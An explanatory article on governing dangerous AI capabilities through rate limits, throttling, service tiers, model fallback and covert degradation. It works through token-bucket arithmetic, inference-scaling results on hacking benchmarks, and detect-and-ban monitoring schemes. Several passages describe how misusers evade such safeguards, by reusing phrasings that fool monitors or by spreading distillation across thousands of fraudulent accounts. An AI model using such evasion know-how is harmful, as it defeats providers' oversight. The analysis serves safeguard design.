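# Throttling, rate limits and service tiers as ways to govern dangerous AI capabilities

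## What is differentiated service, and how does it apply to AI?

Differentiated service means serving some users or requests faster, in larger amounts or at higher quality than others on the same system. Internet providers have done this for two decades by slowing some kinds of traffic but not others. AI companies do it when they sell priority access or cap usage on free accounts. This matters for AI safety because many abilities of large models are dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. A company worried about misuse can refuse a request, but it can also answer more slowly, in smaller amounts or with a weaker model.

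### One flagged request

Suppose a user asks a commercial AI model to write a working exploit for a known flaw in server software. A classifier, a program that labels requests or answers that fall into a risky category, flags the message. The same text could come from a security engineer testing an employer's machines or from an attacker planning to break into someone else's.

The provider may give full service anyway, with the usual model at the usual speed. Or it may impose a rate limit, which caps how many requests or tokens a user can consume in a given time. A token is the unit of text providers use to measure model use, about three quarters of an English word. Under a rate limit the user still gets the exploit, but someone who wants several hundred has to spread the work over days. The provider may also make the user wait longer, by putting this one answer in a slow queue or by slowing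 everything the account does. Throttling means deliberately slowing service to a user, an application or a kind of request, and a latency tier is a class of service with its own expected wait.

With fallback, the provider sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of slowing the response. That model may produce a cruder exploit or none at all. AI companies already use such fallbacks for safety. With covert degradation, the provider also lowers the quality of the answer but does not tell the user, who might receive subtly worse code without knowing it. Denial means refusing the request or blocking the user's access to a model or capability.

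Some providers offer trusted access, which gives fuller or less restricted capability to users who have passed identity or purpose checks. The security engineer might recover full service by proving who she is.

*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, lists the common responses to a flagged request: blocking or modifying the answer, ending the session, sending the content to a human reviewer and, in severe cases, going to the police. Developers typically match the response to the severity of the threat. The list does not include slower service. The report later discusses rate limits and latency as conditions that affect how much a test of safeguards can reveal. According to the Forum, many developers give their testers at least as much as they expect attackers to have, including higher rate limits, so that their risk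 estimates err on the cautious side. This practice only makes sense if developers think rate limits hold attackers back at least somewhat.

### Three distinctions

People use the word "throttling" for policies that have little in common, and three distinctions help to keep them apart.

Usage limits can either ignore content or be triggered by it. A content-blind limit measures only the amount of use, so a poem and an exploit of the same length use up the same allowance. A content-triggered limit depends on a classifier and inherits its mistakes. The Frontier Model Forum notes that systems tuned to catch most concerning behavior often refuse harmless queries too. A content-blind limit avoids those mistakes, but it slows honest heavy users and does nothing about malicious users who stay under the limit.

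Another distinction is between limits that a provider sets for capacity or revenue and limits that it sets for risk. In practice the two are hard to separate. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the company's guide for developers, says its limits exist to "mitigate misuse and manage capacity". OpenAI's *Rate limits* gives three reasons: preventing abuse, sharing access fairly and managing the load on its servers. Its example of abuse is someone flooding the system with requests to overload it, which is an attack on the service and not a dangerous use of the model's answers. But OpenAI also advises developers who build on its models to cap each user's usage to protect against automated, high-volume misuse.

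Knowing why a provider set a limit helps predict how the limit will change. A provider can relax a capacity limit when it buys more chips or the customer pays more. Neither makes a dangerous request safer, so a limit set for risk should stay the same in both cases. Outsiders often can't tell whether a limit was set for capacity or risk. For example, on its lowest standard tier, Anthropic allows 100,000 output tokens a minute from its Claude Fable 5.x models and 400,000 from Claude Opus 5.5. Either scarce hardware or caution about a more capable model could explain the gap.

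The remaining distinction is between disclosed and hidden limits. A user who exceeds a rate limit normally gets an error message, often with the number of seconds to wait before trying again. A deliberate delay is easier to hide because it looks like a busy server. A provider may also disclose a downgrade only to the developer whose software sent the request, in which case the people using that software learn of it only if the developer tells them.

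Here is how the responses usually sort, though a provider could build most of them differently:

| Response | Usual trigger | Usual purpose | Can the user tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Volume of use | Capacity and revenue, sometimes misuse | Yes, from an error message |
| Longer wait | Price tier or server load | Capacity and revenue | Only with a notice |
| Fallback | Content | Risk | Only with a notice |
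| Covert degradation | Content, or suspicion of the user | Risk | No |
| Denial | Content or identity | Risk | Usually |

### How a rate limit works

The standard algorithm for rate limiting is the token bucket. Anthropic uses it for its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models. Network engineers devised the algorithm long before language models existed, and its "tokens" were originally permits to send data. When an AI provider limits usage by amount of text, each permit covers one token of text.

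Picture a bucket that holds at most *b* permits and refills at a steady rate of *r* permits a minute. Each token of use takes out one permit. When the bucket is full, any further permits spill over and the user loses them. When it is empty, the user has to wait for the refill. Over any stretch of *t* minutes, then,

use ≤ *b* + *rt*

The bucket holds at most *b* at the start and gains at most *rt* over time *t*, so no one can take out more than *b* + *rt*. *Controlled-Load Network* (Wroclawski, 1997), an internet standard for routers, uses the same bound to decide whether a stream of traffic has stayed within its agreed limits.

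If a bucket has *b* = 50,000 tokens and *r* = 10,000 tokens per minute, a user who starts with a full bucket can consume 50,000 tokens (roughly 37,500 words) at once. The empty bucket then takes five minutes to refill. The user can consume at most 50,000 + 60 × 10,000 = 650,000 tokens in an hour, and 50,000 + 1,440 × 10,000 = 14.45 million tokens (nearly 11 million words) in a day.

The bucket size *b* controls bursts, and the refill rate *r* controls total volume. Over a day, *b* contributes only about a third of one percent of the total. Permits stop accumulating once the bucket is full, so someone who stays away all night comes back to 50,000 permits, not several million. A harmful task that needs fewer than 50,000 tokens doesn't reach any limit.

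The bound applies per account, not per person. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a university networking textbook, shows that *N* streams with identical buckets can together use *N* times the rate and *N* times the burst. Ten accounts with the bucket above could therefore consume up to 144.5 million tokens in a day.

When a request arrives at an empty bucket, network engineers can delay it (shaping), drop it (policing), or let it through with a mark that gives it lower priority. AI providers use versions of all three. A slow queue works much like shaping. Rejecting a request with an error and an instruction to try again later is policing. Moving a customer's excess requests from a fast tier to the ordinary one corresponds to marking.

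Under Wroclawski's standard, when a stream exceeds its limit, a router may degrade the whole stream equally or give worse service only to the part over the limit. An AI provider could likewise slow the entire account of the user who asked for the exploit, or only the flagged requests. The standard also requires the router to try to deliver the excess if there is spare capacity, and to keep it from hurting other customers who stayed within their limits.

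### The tiers that AI companies already sell

Every major provider already differentiates service, mostly by spending and usage history. OpenAI moves an organization up automatically as its total credit purchases grow. At $5 it reaches the Build tier, with 5,000 requests and one million tokens a minute on the larger models. At $500 it reaches Grow, with 15,000 requests and 40 million tokens a minute. Reaching a tier does not guarantee access to a particular model. Anthropic sorts organizations into Start, Build and Scale tiers by usage history and account standing. It may first place new customers in an Evaluation tier with lower limits, which it describes as part of its effort to prevent fraud and abuse.

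The effect of a rate limit also depends on what the provider counts. Anthropic's input limits on Claude don't count text that the system has recently processed and stored. Under a nominal limit of two million input tokens a minute, a customer who draws 80 percent of its input from that store can process ten million.

For small customers, the monthly spending cap limits total volume, while the per-minute cap mainly protects the servers. OpenAI caps an organization on the Build tier at $500 of use a month. In the fall of 2026, its promotional price for the GPT-5.6 Sol model worked out to $20 per million output tokens, so $500 bought 25 million output tokens. A customer generating one million tokens a minute would have used up the month's allowance in 25 minutes.

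Providers sell waiting time as well. Google's *Flex inference* compares the four tiers for its Gemini models:

| Tier | Price against standard | Wait | When capacity runs short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 75–100% more | Seconds | Google does not drop these requests |
| Standard | Full price | Seconds to minutes | Medium-high to high reliability |
| Flex | 50% less | 1–15 minutes (target) | Google may drop these requests |
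| Batch | 50% less | Up to 24 hours | High reliability for large volumes |

AI companies already routinely downgrade service for capacity reasons and disclose it. Google's *Gemini API optimization and inference* says that priority customers who exceed their limit get standard service instead of an error. OpenAI's *Fast mode* describes a service that runs at up to 2.5 times the usual speed, at twice the standard price for GPT-5.6 Sol. When a customer's traffic rises too quickly, OpenAI may drop some requests to standard speed, in which case it charges the standard price and names the tier in the response. OpenAI also sells a flex tier, at batch prices, for customers who can tolerate slow answers and occasional unavailability. Anthropic's *Service tiers* describes a priority tier that the company no longer sells but still provides under existing commitments, and each response reports which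 tier handled it.

These commercial tiers charge half price to customers who can wait until the next day and let them queue work in bulk. Anthropic, for example, lets even a Start customer keep 200,000 batch requests in its queue. This is a problem for anyone who wants to reuse the tiers for safety, because a person planning misuse with no deadline would benefit from the same low price and high volume. A provider that wanted to limit harm by slowing service would also have to cut volume.

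*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys twenty ways to govern AI at the point of use instead of during training, including ordinary quotas. Ansari defines these as limits the platform sets on requests, tokens or computation for each organization, user or key, with different tiers for free, paid and enterprise customers. Ansari calls quotas a "regulatory chokepoint" because "changing quotas changes the deployable inference budget without requiring new infrastructure". The inference budget is the amount of computation that customers can use to run the model.

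Ansari rates the mechanism as deployable today, since Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish such limits. The rating covers whether the limits can be put in place, not how well they would govern dangerous capabilities. Across the whole survey, Ansari finds such readiness only where the company serving the model cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. The definition also sorts customers by what they pay, and buying $500 of credit doesn't show that a customer has good intentions. Differentiated service becomes a safety measure only once a provider or regulator sorts customers or requests by risk, which the quota system cannot do on its own. Among existing arrangements, Anthropic's comes closest. Ansari records that its enforcement against prohibited uses escalates from throttling to suspension to termination.

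### Why compare AI with networks?

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat traffic equally, apart from reasonable network management. *Measuring How Networks Manage Internet Traffic Helps Uphold Net Neutrality* (Shmeis, 2024) describes the dispute over this principle. Operators say they slow certain traffic, such as video, to protect their infrastructure from high-bandwidth applications. Regulators, content companies and consumers worry that the practice harms users and distorts competition between services. Operators usually slow traffic with a rate-limiter, a queue with a low preset speed. Traffic that passes through it arrives more slowly and with more losses. Regulators in several countries have turned net neutrality into law.

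The comparison with network operators is useful because AI providers also ration a shared, expensive resource, sell it in tiers, and can give technical reasons for decisions that suit them commercially. Networks also have a longer record, and researchers have measured how operators slowed traffic and how users got around it. There is much less evidence of this kind for AI so far. Shmeis argues that whatever people think of traffic management, they need transparency to judge which techniques are acceptable, and this argument applies to AI providers with little change.

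The analogy with network operators fails in one important way, because a network carries other people's content while an AI provider produces the answer itself. An operator that slows a video usually knows only what kind of traffic it is. An AI provider's system has to process a request to answer it, so the provider can judge the risk of that request, and it bears more responsibility for the output. A rule of equal treatment therefore makes less sense for an AI provider that has reason to think a request would produce an exploit than for a carrier with no good grounds to discriminate.

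Because an AI provider produces the answer itself, it can also return a worse one at full speed. Carriers can delay or drop packets but do not normally rewrite them, so fallback and covert degradation have no close equivalent in the history of throttling.

Delay also has a different effect. Slowing live video is so effective because video that arrives late is close to useless, but an exploit that takes fifteen minutes to arrive works just as well as one that arrives at once.

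## Does rationing a model reduce the harm it can do?

Login systems give the clearest example of a limit on attempts stopping an attack. Suppose a website protects its accounts with six-digit one-time codes. Each guess has one chance in a million of being right, so an attacker who submits ten guesses a second has about a 58 percent chance of getting in within a day. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the current US standard in SP 800-63B-4, part of its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025). It generally allows at most 100 failed attempts in a row with one password or code generator on one account, after which the website must disable that password or generator. This cuts the attacker's chance to one in 10,000. NIST chose 100 to balance the odds of a lucky guess against the trouble of restoring accounts when people lock themselves out.

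AI providers can't count on the features that make this limit work. Guessing a code takes a huge number of tries, while typing one's own takes one or two, so a cap of 100 hardly affects honest users. A website can also reliably tell whether a guess is wrong, while an AI provider often can't tell whether a request is malicious. Finally, the cap applies to the account under attack, which the attacker can't swap for a new one, whereas AI rate limits apply to the requester's own account.

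NIST's cap also doesn't refill while the failures continue, whereas a token bucket refills every minute and so only delays an attacker. If a login system allowed one guess a minute, an attacker would have about a 41 percent chance of getting in within a year.

### Many answers or few

How much rationing helps depends first on how much model use a harm requires. Volume harms require a great deal, either in one long task, such as breaking into a company's network step by step, or across many short ones, such as mass fraud. Other harms may require only a few answers, such as the one step missing from a weapons protocol that someone has otherwise worked out.

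Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities, requires a large volume of exchanges, and a few hundred would be of little use to a developer attempting it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

The numbers for weapons and cybercrime are much rougher. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, dates from when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were the leading models. It assumes that a small team of non-experts would need hundreds or perhaps thousands of answers before a model substantially helped them build a biological weapon, because they would get stuck repeatedly and need the equivalent of many hours of expert advice. For cybercrime,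 it suggests that keeping damage below $100 million might only require keeping criminal queries below about 100,000. The reasoning is that thousands of people already hack for a living, so a model that isn't vastly better than they are adds harm mainly by making their labor cheaper.

In a footnote to its essay, Redwood Research considers whether as few as 1 to 30 queries could be dangerous for biological weapons, because the model occasionally gives a very good idea or points to exactly the right resource. Redwood doubts that this would help much but allows that the point "might be a crux". The case for rationing also depends on this point, because if 30 answers are enough, no usable limit on volume will prevent the harm.

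All of these figures are guesses. The cybercrime figure is also dated, because models can now carry out long attacks on test networks by themselves. Researchers have measured how many tokens such an attack takes, which is more informative than the number of questions.

### What more tokens buy

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures how a model's success changes with its inference compute, the computation spent on running it. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The study covers 12 models and seven benchmarks, though no model was tested on all seven. The team tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. For cybersecurity, it reused earlier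 AISI data from ten models on 71 short hacking exercises and from five models on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network.

Each model attempted each task five times per condition. The five main benchmarks had two conditions, one in which the model learned whether each submitted answer was correct and one in which it did not. The cyber runs used only the condition with feedback. When a run grew too long for the model's working memory, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary. The model could keep submitting answers until it succeeded, started repeating itself or ran out of tokens. The team then calculated the share of runs that had succeeded within each possible token budget.

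| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Effect of the larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 points |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 points |
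| HealthBench Hard | Clinical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 points |
| Cyber exercises | Short hacking tasks | – | 50 million | All ten models still improving |
| The Last Ones | 32-step network attack | – | 100 million | Three of five models still improving |

"Still improving" here means that success was rising by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens when the budget ran out. On The Last Ones, the oldest and newest models had levelled off. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seems to have reached the limit of its ability. The newest, Claude Mythos Preview, probably levelled off because it had already completed most of the attack.

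The gains on the two software benchmarks were small because the usual token budgets there are already large, not because programming needs few tokens. According to AISI's companion article, *More compute, more capability*, going from one million to ten million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25 percent. A tight ration would therefore also hurt programmers doing legitimate work.

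Tests with small token budgets substantially understated what models could do in cybersecurity. AISI reports that models solved around 8 percent of its short hacking tasks only when given ten million tokens or more. No model completed The Last Ones, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million. AISI also estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, leading models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a human about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they succeed at the same rate on tasks that take about 14 hours.

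Across AISI's hacking tasks and a set of software tasks from the research group METR, the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human needs. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. Tasks vary widely around this trend, but it suggests that a ration would restrict long intrusions the most.

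Of the tasks in these data, HealthBench's clinical questions come closest to a harm that needs few answers. All six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens on HealthBench, and giving them hundreds of times more barely helped. AISI thinks extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. If a dangerous question resembles a clinical one, a model will answer it about as well under a strict ration as without one. This won't hold for every difficult question, because extra tokens did help on the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. McFadyen and colleagues also caution that the flat HealthBench result may partly reflect their setup or the automated grader.

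### Small cuts do little, and models need fewer tokens over time

The shape of the cyber curves matters for anyone setting a limit. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, success rises roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling of tokens adds about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with two million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. If success follows the logarithm exactly, then for a budget of *B* tokens,

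success (%) = 5 + 25 × log(*B* / 2 million) / log 25

Halving the budget from 50 million to 25 million leaves a success rate of about 25 percent. Cutting it by 90 percent, to 5 million, still leaves 12 percent. To lower the success rate substantially, a provider has to cut the budget by a factor of ten or more.

A limit that works today will also weaken as models improve. On the 27 hacking tasks that every tested model could solve, the newest model needed only about 40 percent as many output tokens as the oldest, according to the trend that McFadyen and colleagues fitted. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports tests that limit models to 2.5 million tokens per task, which AISI calls relatively low, so that it can compare models over time. The six longest tasks would each take a human expert eight hours or more. Under this limit, Mythos Preview solved all six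 on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. A provider that had chosen 2.5 million tokens as a safe allowance in 2025 would have had to lower it within months.

### Attackers and defenders

Rationing would be more attractive if only attackers needed the extra tokens. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) offers some evidence on this by measuring models' success against dollars spent on offensive and defensive security work. The offensive work was Cybench, a set of 39 hacking challenges. The defensive work was BOTS v1, in which an analyst reconstructs two attacks by searching a fictional company's logs and answering 31 questions.

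The paper uses completed runs to calculate how each model would have scored with a limit of $0.80 per task, and compares this with the full result, where the limit was usually $2.10.

| Model | Cybench: $0.80 limit → full run | BOTS v1: $0.80 limit → full run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% → 74.4% | 91.3% → 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% → 86.3% | 73.0% → 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% → 94.0% | 74.1% → 81.0% |

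For the first two models, extra money helped the attacker much more than the defender. Kassianik and colleagues also doubled DeepSeek v4 Flash's limit on the defensive work, from $2.10 to $4.20. The model made about 500 more tool calls, such as searches of the logs, but its score rose by less than one point, well within the margin of error. They argue that a larger budget on Cybench lets the agent explore more and gives it more chances to recover from a false start, while on BOTS the extra searches often come after the agent has already missed the crucial clue.

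GPT-5.5, by contrast, gained more on defense than on offense, because it had already solved nearly all the hacking challenges cheaply. A limit of $0.80 would hardly have slowed this model, the strongest attacker in the comparison, but would have lowered its defense score by seven points.

The defensive benchmark is also narrow, and some models seem to have seen its answers in training. It uses an old public dataset, and three of the models earned about half the points from the question text alone, without access to the logs. Much defensive work is nothing like searching logs. A company trying to find flaws in its own software before criminals do has to search in much the same way they do, so a ration would presumably slow both. The study is therefore at best weak evidence that rationing favors defenders.

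### From benchmarks to real attacks

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* notes that its simulated networks lack active defenders and that models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. The agents also start with access to the network. AISI therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Against live defenders, an attack might need many more tokens than in the simulation, which would make a token limit more effective. Or it might fail at any budget because someone notices it, in which case the limit would make no difference.

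Other differences probably make rationing look more effective in the tests than it would be in practice. The researchers permanently stopped each run when it reached its budget, whereas a person who reaches a rate limit can continue after a wait. That person can also do some of the work by hand in the meantime or save the model for the hardest steps. Unlike a criminal with rationed access, the agents in Kassianik and colleagues' experiments had no reason to economize, because they didn't know they had a budget. McFadyen and colleagues also deliberately used basic methods, and they describe their results as a lower bound on what models can do with extra computation.

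The curves also measure success at a given task, but harm depends just as much on how many victims an attacker can reach. A ration could cut the total damage by reducing the number of attacks, even if each attack were as likely to succeed as before. No benchmark here measures this effect, but simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of its size.

### What one account can do

Take the token bucket from before, which holds 50,000 tokens and refills at 10,000 a minute. The user starts with a full bucket. A task that needs *K* tokens, where *K* is larger than 50,000, has to wait at least

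(*K* − 50,000) / 10,000 minutes

A task that uses 100 million tokens, the largest budget AISI used on The Last Ones, takes 9,995 minutes, or about 6.9 days, while a 2,000-token answer arrives immediately. The table applies the formula to the harms discussed so far, assuming each answer or exchange uses 2,000 tokens.

| Use of the model | Tokens | Minimum wait on one account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 answer | 2,000 | None |
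| 30 answers | 60,000 | 1 minute |
| 100 answers | 200,000 | 15 minutes |
| 1,000 answers | 2 million | 3.3 hours |
| Smallest budget that completed The Last Ones | 30 million | 2.1 days |
| A 100-million-token task | 100 million | 6.9 days |
| 100,000 answers | 200 million | 13.9 days |
| 16 million exchanges (distillation) | 32 billion | 6.1 years |

The limit makes large-scale distillation infeasible from one account, which helps explain why the companies that Anthropic accused of it used thousands of accounts. It makes a network attack take days, but it delays someone who needs 30 answers about a weapon by only a minute.

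A modest allowance can still permit a harm that takes many answers, such as mass fraud, when each answer is short. If a fraudulent email takes 500 tokens, the account's daily allowance is enough for nearly 29,000 of them.

In practice, the waits would often be shorter than in the table. The AISI budgets count all the text a model reads and writes, and an agent rereads much of the same text at every step. Anthropic's limit doesn't count recently stored text. Under a limit like that, if such text made up 80 percent of the 100 million tokens, the wait would fall from 6.9 days to 1.4.

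Commercial limits are also far looser than this example. OpenAI's Build tier allows one million tokens a minute, so the limit would delay a 100-million-token task by less than two hours. Price isn't much of an obstacle either. In trials that AISI reported in early 2026, the average run capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10, and every run cost less than $60.

A provider could set a much stricter limit. To stretch the 100-million-token task to 30 days, it would have to cut the refill rate to about 2,300 tokens a minute. That still allows more than two million words a day, which is plenty for someone who only chats with the model. But a difficult programming task can take an agent 16 million tokens, the top of the usual range on SWE-Bench Pro, and the programmer would wait almost five days for it. A strict limit on everyone would therefore be hard to sustain, so a provider would want to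 apply it only to risky requests or unknown users.

### When delay helps

A provider can also slow each answer without capping how many the user gets. The time this adds to a task depends on how many steps the user has to take one after another. If each step needs the result of the last, a delay of *d* on each of *n* steps adds *n* × *d* to the task. If the requests are independent, the user can submit them all at once, which adds only *d*.

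On Cybench, GPT-5.5 made an average of about 21 tool calls per challenge, and DeepSeek v4 Flash made about 145. If each call requires a new answer from the model and each answer takes 15 minutes, the upper end of Google's target for its cheap "flex" tier, the delay would add about five hours for GPT-5.5 and 36 hours for DeepSeek. A full day's wait per answer would add three weeks for GPT-5.5 and nearly five months for DeepSeek. But a fraudster who orders 10,000 emails in one batch would get them all the next day. Delay therefore works best against long chains of steps, such as intrusions, and less well against a strong model that needs fewer steps.

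Some attacks fail if the model is even slightly slow. A fraudster using a model to hold a phone conversation in a cloned voice can't keep the victim waiting for replies, and an intruder's agent may have to react while defenders are shutting it out. Delaying responses by a minute may stop these uses as effectively as refusing them. The provider would need to distinguish these uses from legitimate ones, though, because customer service lines and emergency responders also need instant answers.

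Delay can also help when an attacker has to act before the target's owner patches a flaw. If the owner patches it in three days, an attacker who has to wait 6.9 days for a working exploit arrives too late. If the owner takes 30 days, the attacker still has about 23 days to use it, and an owner who never installs the patch gains nothing from the delay. Defenders increasingly use the same models to find and fix flaws, so slowing everyone equally also postpones the patch, and the delay helps only to the extent that it slows attackers more than defenders.

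Slower answers would do little to hinder most other harmful work. Someone planning to make a weapon needs weeks or months to obtain materials and do laboratory work, so an answer that arrives a day late barely changes the schedule. The same goes for writing malicious software for later use or collecting training data for a rival model, as long as the total allowance is large enough. This argument is based on how such attacks work, because the studies above limited tokens, money or tool calls, not the speed of answers.

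Having to wait probably discourages people less than having to work. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) models risk by estimating how long a novice would need to cause a large-scale harm and how much time such people are willing to spend on it. In this model, safeguards reduce risk by making the harm take longer than people are willing to spend. But the time measured for safeguards is time spent working to get around them, which is much more tiring than waiting. Someone might give up after a week of failed attempts to trick a model, but probably wouldn't if software spent that week working through a queue while they did something else. A provider therefore shouldn't count a day of delay as equal to a day of effort.

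### Time to detect and ban

Slower use might still help indirectly, by giving the provider time to notice the misuse. The argument starts from the fact that an attacker who needs many answers has to escape detection every time, while the provider needs to catch only one request. Redwood Research gives an early statement of it. In its example, building a biological weapon takes 100 queries, and the monitoring system has just a 5 percent chance of catching each one. The chance of catching the user at least once is

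1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

The monitoring in this example flags only 0.1 percent of ordinary queries, few enough for human experts to read. When the experts confirm an attempt, the provider bans the user and informs the police. Redwood would also put advanced biology behind a separate service where users must show identification, so a banned person can't easily return.

However, the formula uses the number of queries and not their speed, so 100 queries have the same chance of triggering an alarm whether they take a minute or a month. Speed still matters because human review takes time. Under the example bucket, a user can get 100 answers of 2,000 tokens each in 15 minutes. If the reviewers need a day, they will very probably identify the user after the harm is done. Redwood proposes pausing users who have many queries awaiting review, which is a form of throttling.

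A rate limit can do the same job in advance. Suppose a harm takes *n* queries, the user can make *λ* queries a day, and a review takes *A* days. The provider can only act in time on queries whose review finishes before the last answer, which are the first *n* − *λA*. If the monitoring system catches each query with probability *q*, the chance of a ban in time is

1 − (1 − *q*)^(*n* − *λA*)

as long as *λA* is less than *n*, and zero otherwise. With Redwood's figures and a review that takes one day, the results are:

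| Queries allowed per day | Days to make 100 queries | Chance of a ban in time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0% |
| 90 | 1.1 | 40% |
| 50 | 2 | 92% |
| 10 | 10 | 99% |

Giving reviewers time to act is probably the strongest reason to slow a model down, because even a moderate limit can make an otherwise useless review effective. A limit of ten queries a day would be absurd for a general assistant but might be tolerable for a specialized service in advanced virology, at least for users the provider doesn't know yet. Faster review has the same effect, and an automatic system that blocks requests immediately doesn't need the extra time.

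The formula assumes that each query carries an independent risk of being caught. But an attacker who finds a phrasing that fools the monitoring system can reuse it with little added risk. Redwood acknowledges that its scheme fails if a user can reliably get past both the model and its monitors, and hopes that bans will leave users too few chances to learn how. It also considers what happens if more than 200 people try. With 200 attempts and a 99.4 percent chance of catching each, about one should succeed. Redwood suggests that a provider with more than three open investigations should close the service or substantially tighten its checks.

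Clymer and colleagues, including researchers from Redwood and AISI, have since turned this kind of argument into a procedure for testing safeguards. A developer hires people to extract harmful answers and records how many they get over time. Banning the testers' accounts would interrupt the work, so the developer tells them when a ban would have occurred and adds time to their score. A separate group determines how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks. In their example, the developer also updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours to close newly discovered loopholes. None of the developer's six listed safeguards is a rate limit.

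Daily updates can make the delay from a rate limit useful. Over the 6.9 days of the 100-million-token task, the developer would issue six or seven updates, and any of them might close the loophole the attacker was relying on. But the example bucket allows more than 7,000 answers of 2,000 tokens in a single day, so a person who needs only a few hundred would finish before the first update. The procedure is a worked example for a hypothetical developer, so it shows how one could measure the value of extra time but doesn't provide a real measurement.

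High volume doesn't guarantee early detection. Anthropic identified the distillation campaigns, but the companies had still obtained over 16 million exchanges. They used so many accounts that each made fewer than 700 on average.

Extra time to detect misuse helps least against harms that need few answers. With Redwood's 5 percent chance of detection per query, even instant review would give the provider a 79 percent chance of catching someone who needs 30 answers and a 5 percent chance of catching someone who needs one, usually after the answer had arrived. To prevent that single answer, the provider has to recognize the request before responding, and then slowing the response gains little over refusing the request.

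## What graded access have AI companies put in place?

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model can do, and the same price, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Anyone can use Fable 5, but Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners, beginning with Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for organizations that defend critical software. Classifiers screen requests to Fable 5, and Anthropic lifts some of them for Mythos 5. Unlike the commercial tiers, this arrangement bases access on who the customer is and what each request asks for.

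Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, a report on their abilities and risks, lists four subjects that trigger the new classifiers: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and frontier AI development. The last covers work such as building the systems that train large models or designing the chips they run on. At launch, the safeguard for frontier AI development was invisible to users, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) recorded, but Anthropic replaced it with an ordinary fallback two days later.

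For cybersecurity, the screening has two stages. A probe, which reads the model's internal activity while it works, checks all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second language model. That model uses the probe's verdict to help decide whether to stop the conversation. Anthropic trained it mostly on long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because the company considers these the main route to widespread abuse.

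### What happens after a trigger

The user in the first example asks for a working exploit for a known flaw. If she types the request into Anthropic's app, Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model at the time, answers instead of Fable 5, and she sees a notice of the switch. If her company's software sends the same request through the API, Anthropic blocks it by default and returns a reason and a category. The developer can write code that tries another model, or opt in to having Anthropic's servers pass flagged requests to Opus automatically, in which case the response records the switch. A few other interfaces always fall back to another model and log the event.

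A request that the classifier flags thus gets reduced service in the app but is refused in the API, unless the developer has chosen otherwise. One plausible reason is that software built and tested around one model may misbehave when another answers. Anthropic argues that, for people using the app, an answer from Opus is "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

Early data showed a fallback in fewer than 5 percent of Fable sessions. That average includes the many people who never ask about security or biology, so it is weak evidence of how often a security engineer or a virologist loses access to the stronger model.

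Anthropic combined denial with fallback for biology. Its models have long refused a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Fable 5 kept that block and also handed most other biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. The company no longer trusted the narrow block to be enough, partly because of results like one in the system card. Six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defense against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist outscored every team with one, which suggests that Mythos 5 can make up for missing expertise. The exercise was small, but it makes it more plausible that a few good answers could be dangerous.

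### How much the weaker model takes away

Anthropic did not publish separate cybersecurity scores for Fable 5. It reasons that the classifiers fired consistently on every cyber test, so Fable 5 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8. Comparing Opus 4.8 with Mythos 5 therefore gives an estimate of what the fallback withholds:

| Test | What the score measures | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
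| Firefox 147 | Attempts that ended in a full working exploit | 8.8% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench | Share of 16 milestones toward an exploit, for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 40% | 78% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Programs in which the model found a flaw and used it at least to write to memory | 18.2% | 32.4% |
| CyberGym | Known flaws reproduced on the first attempt | 78.1% | 83.8% |

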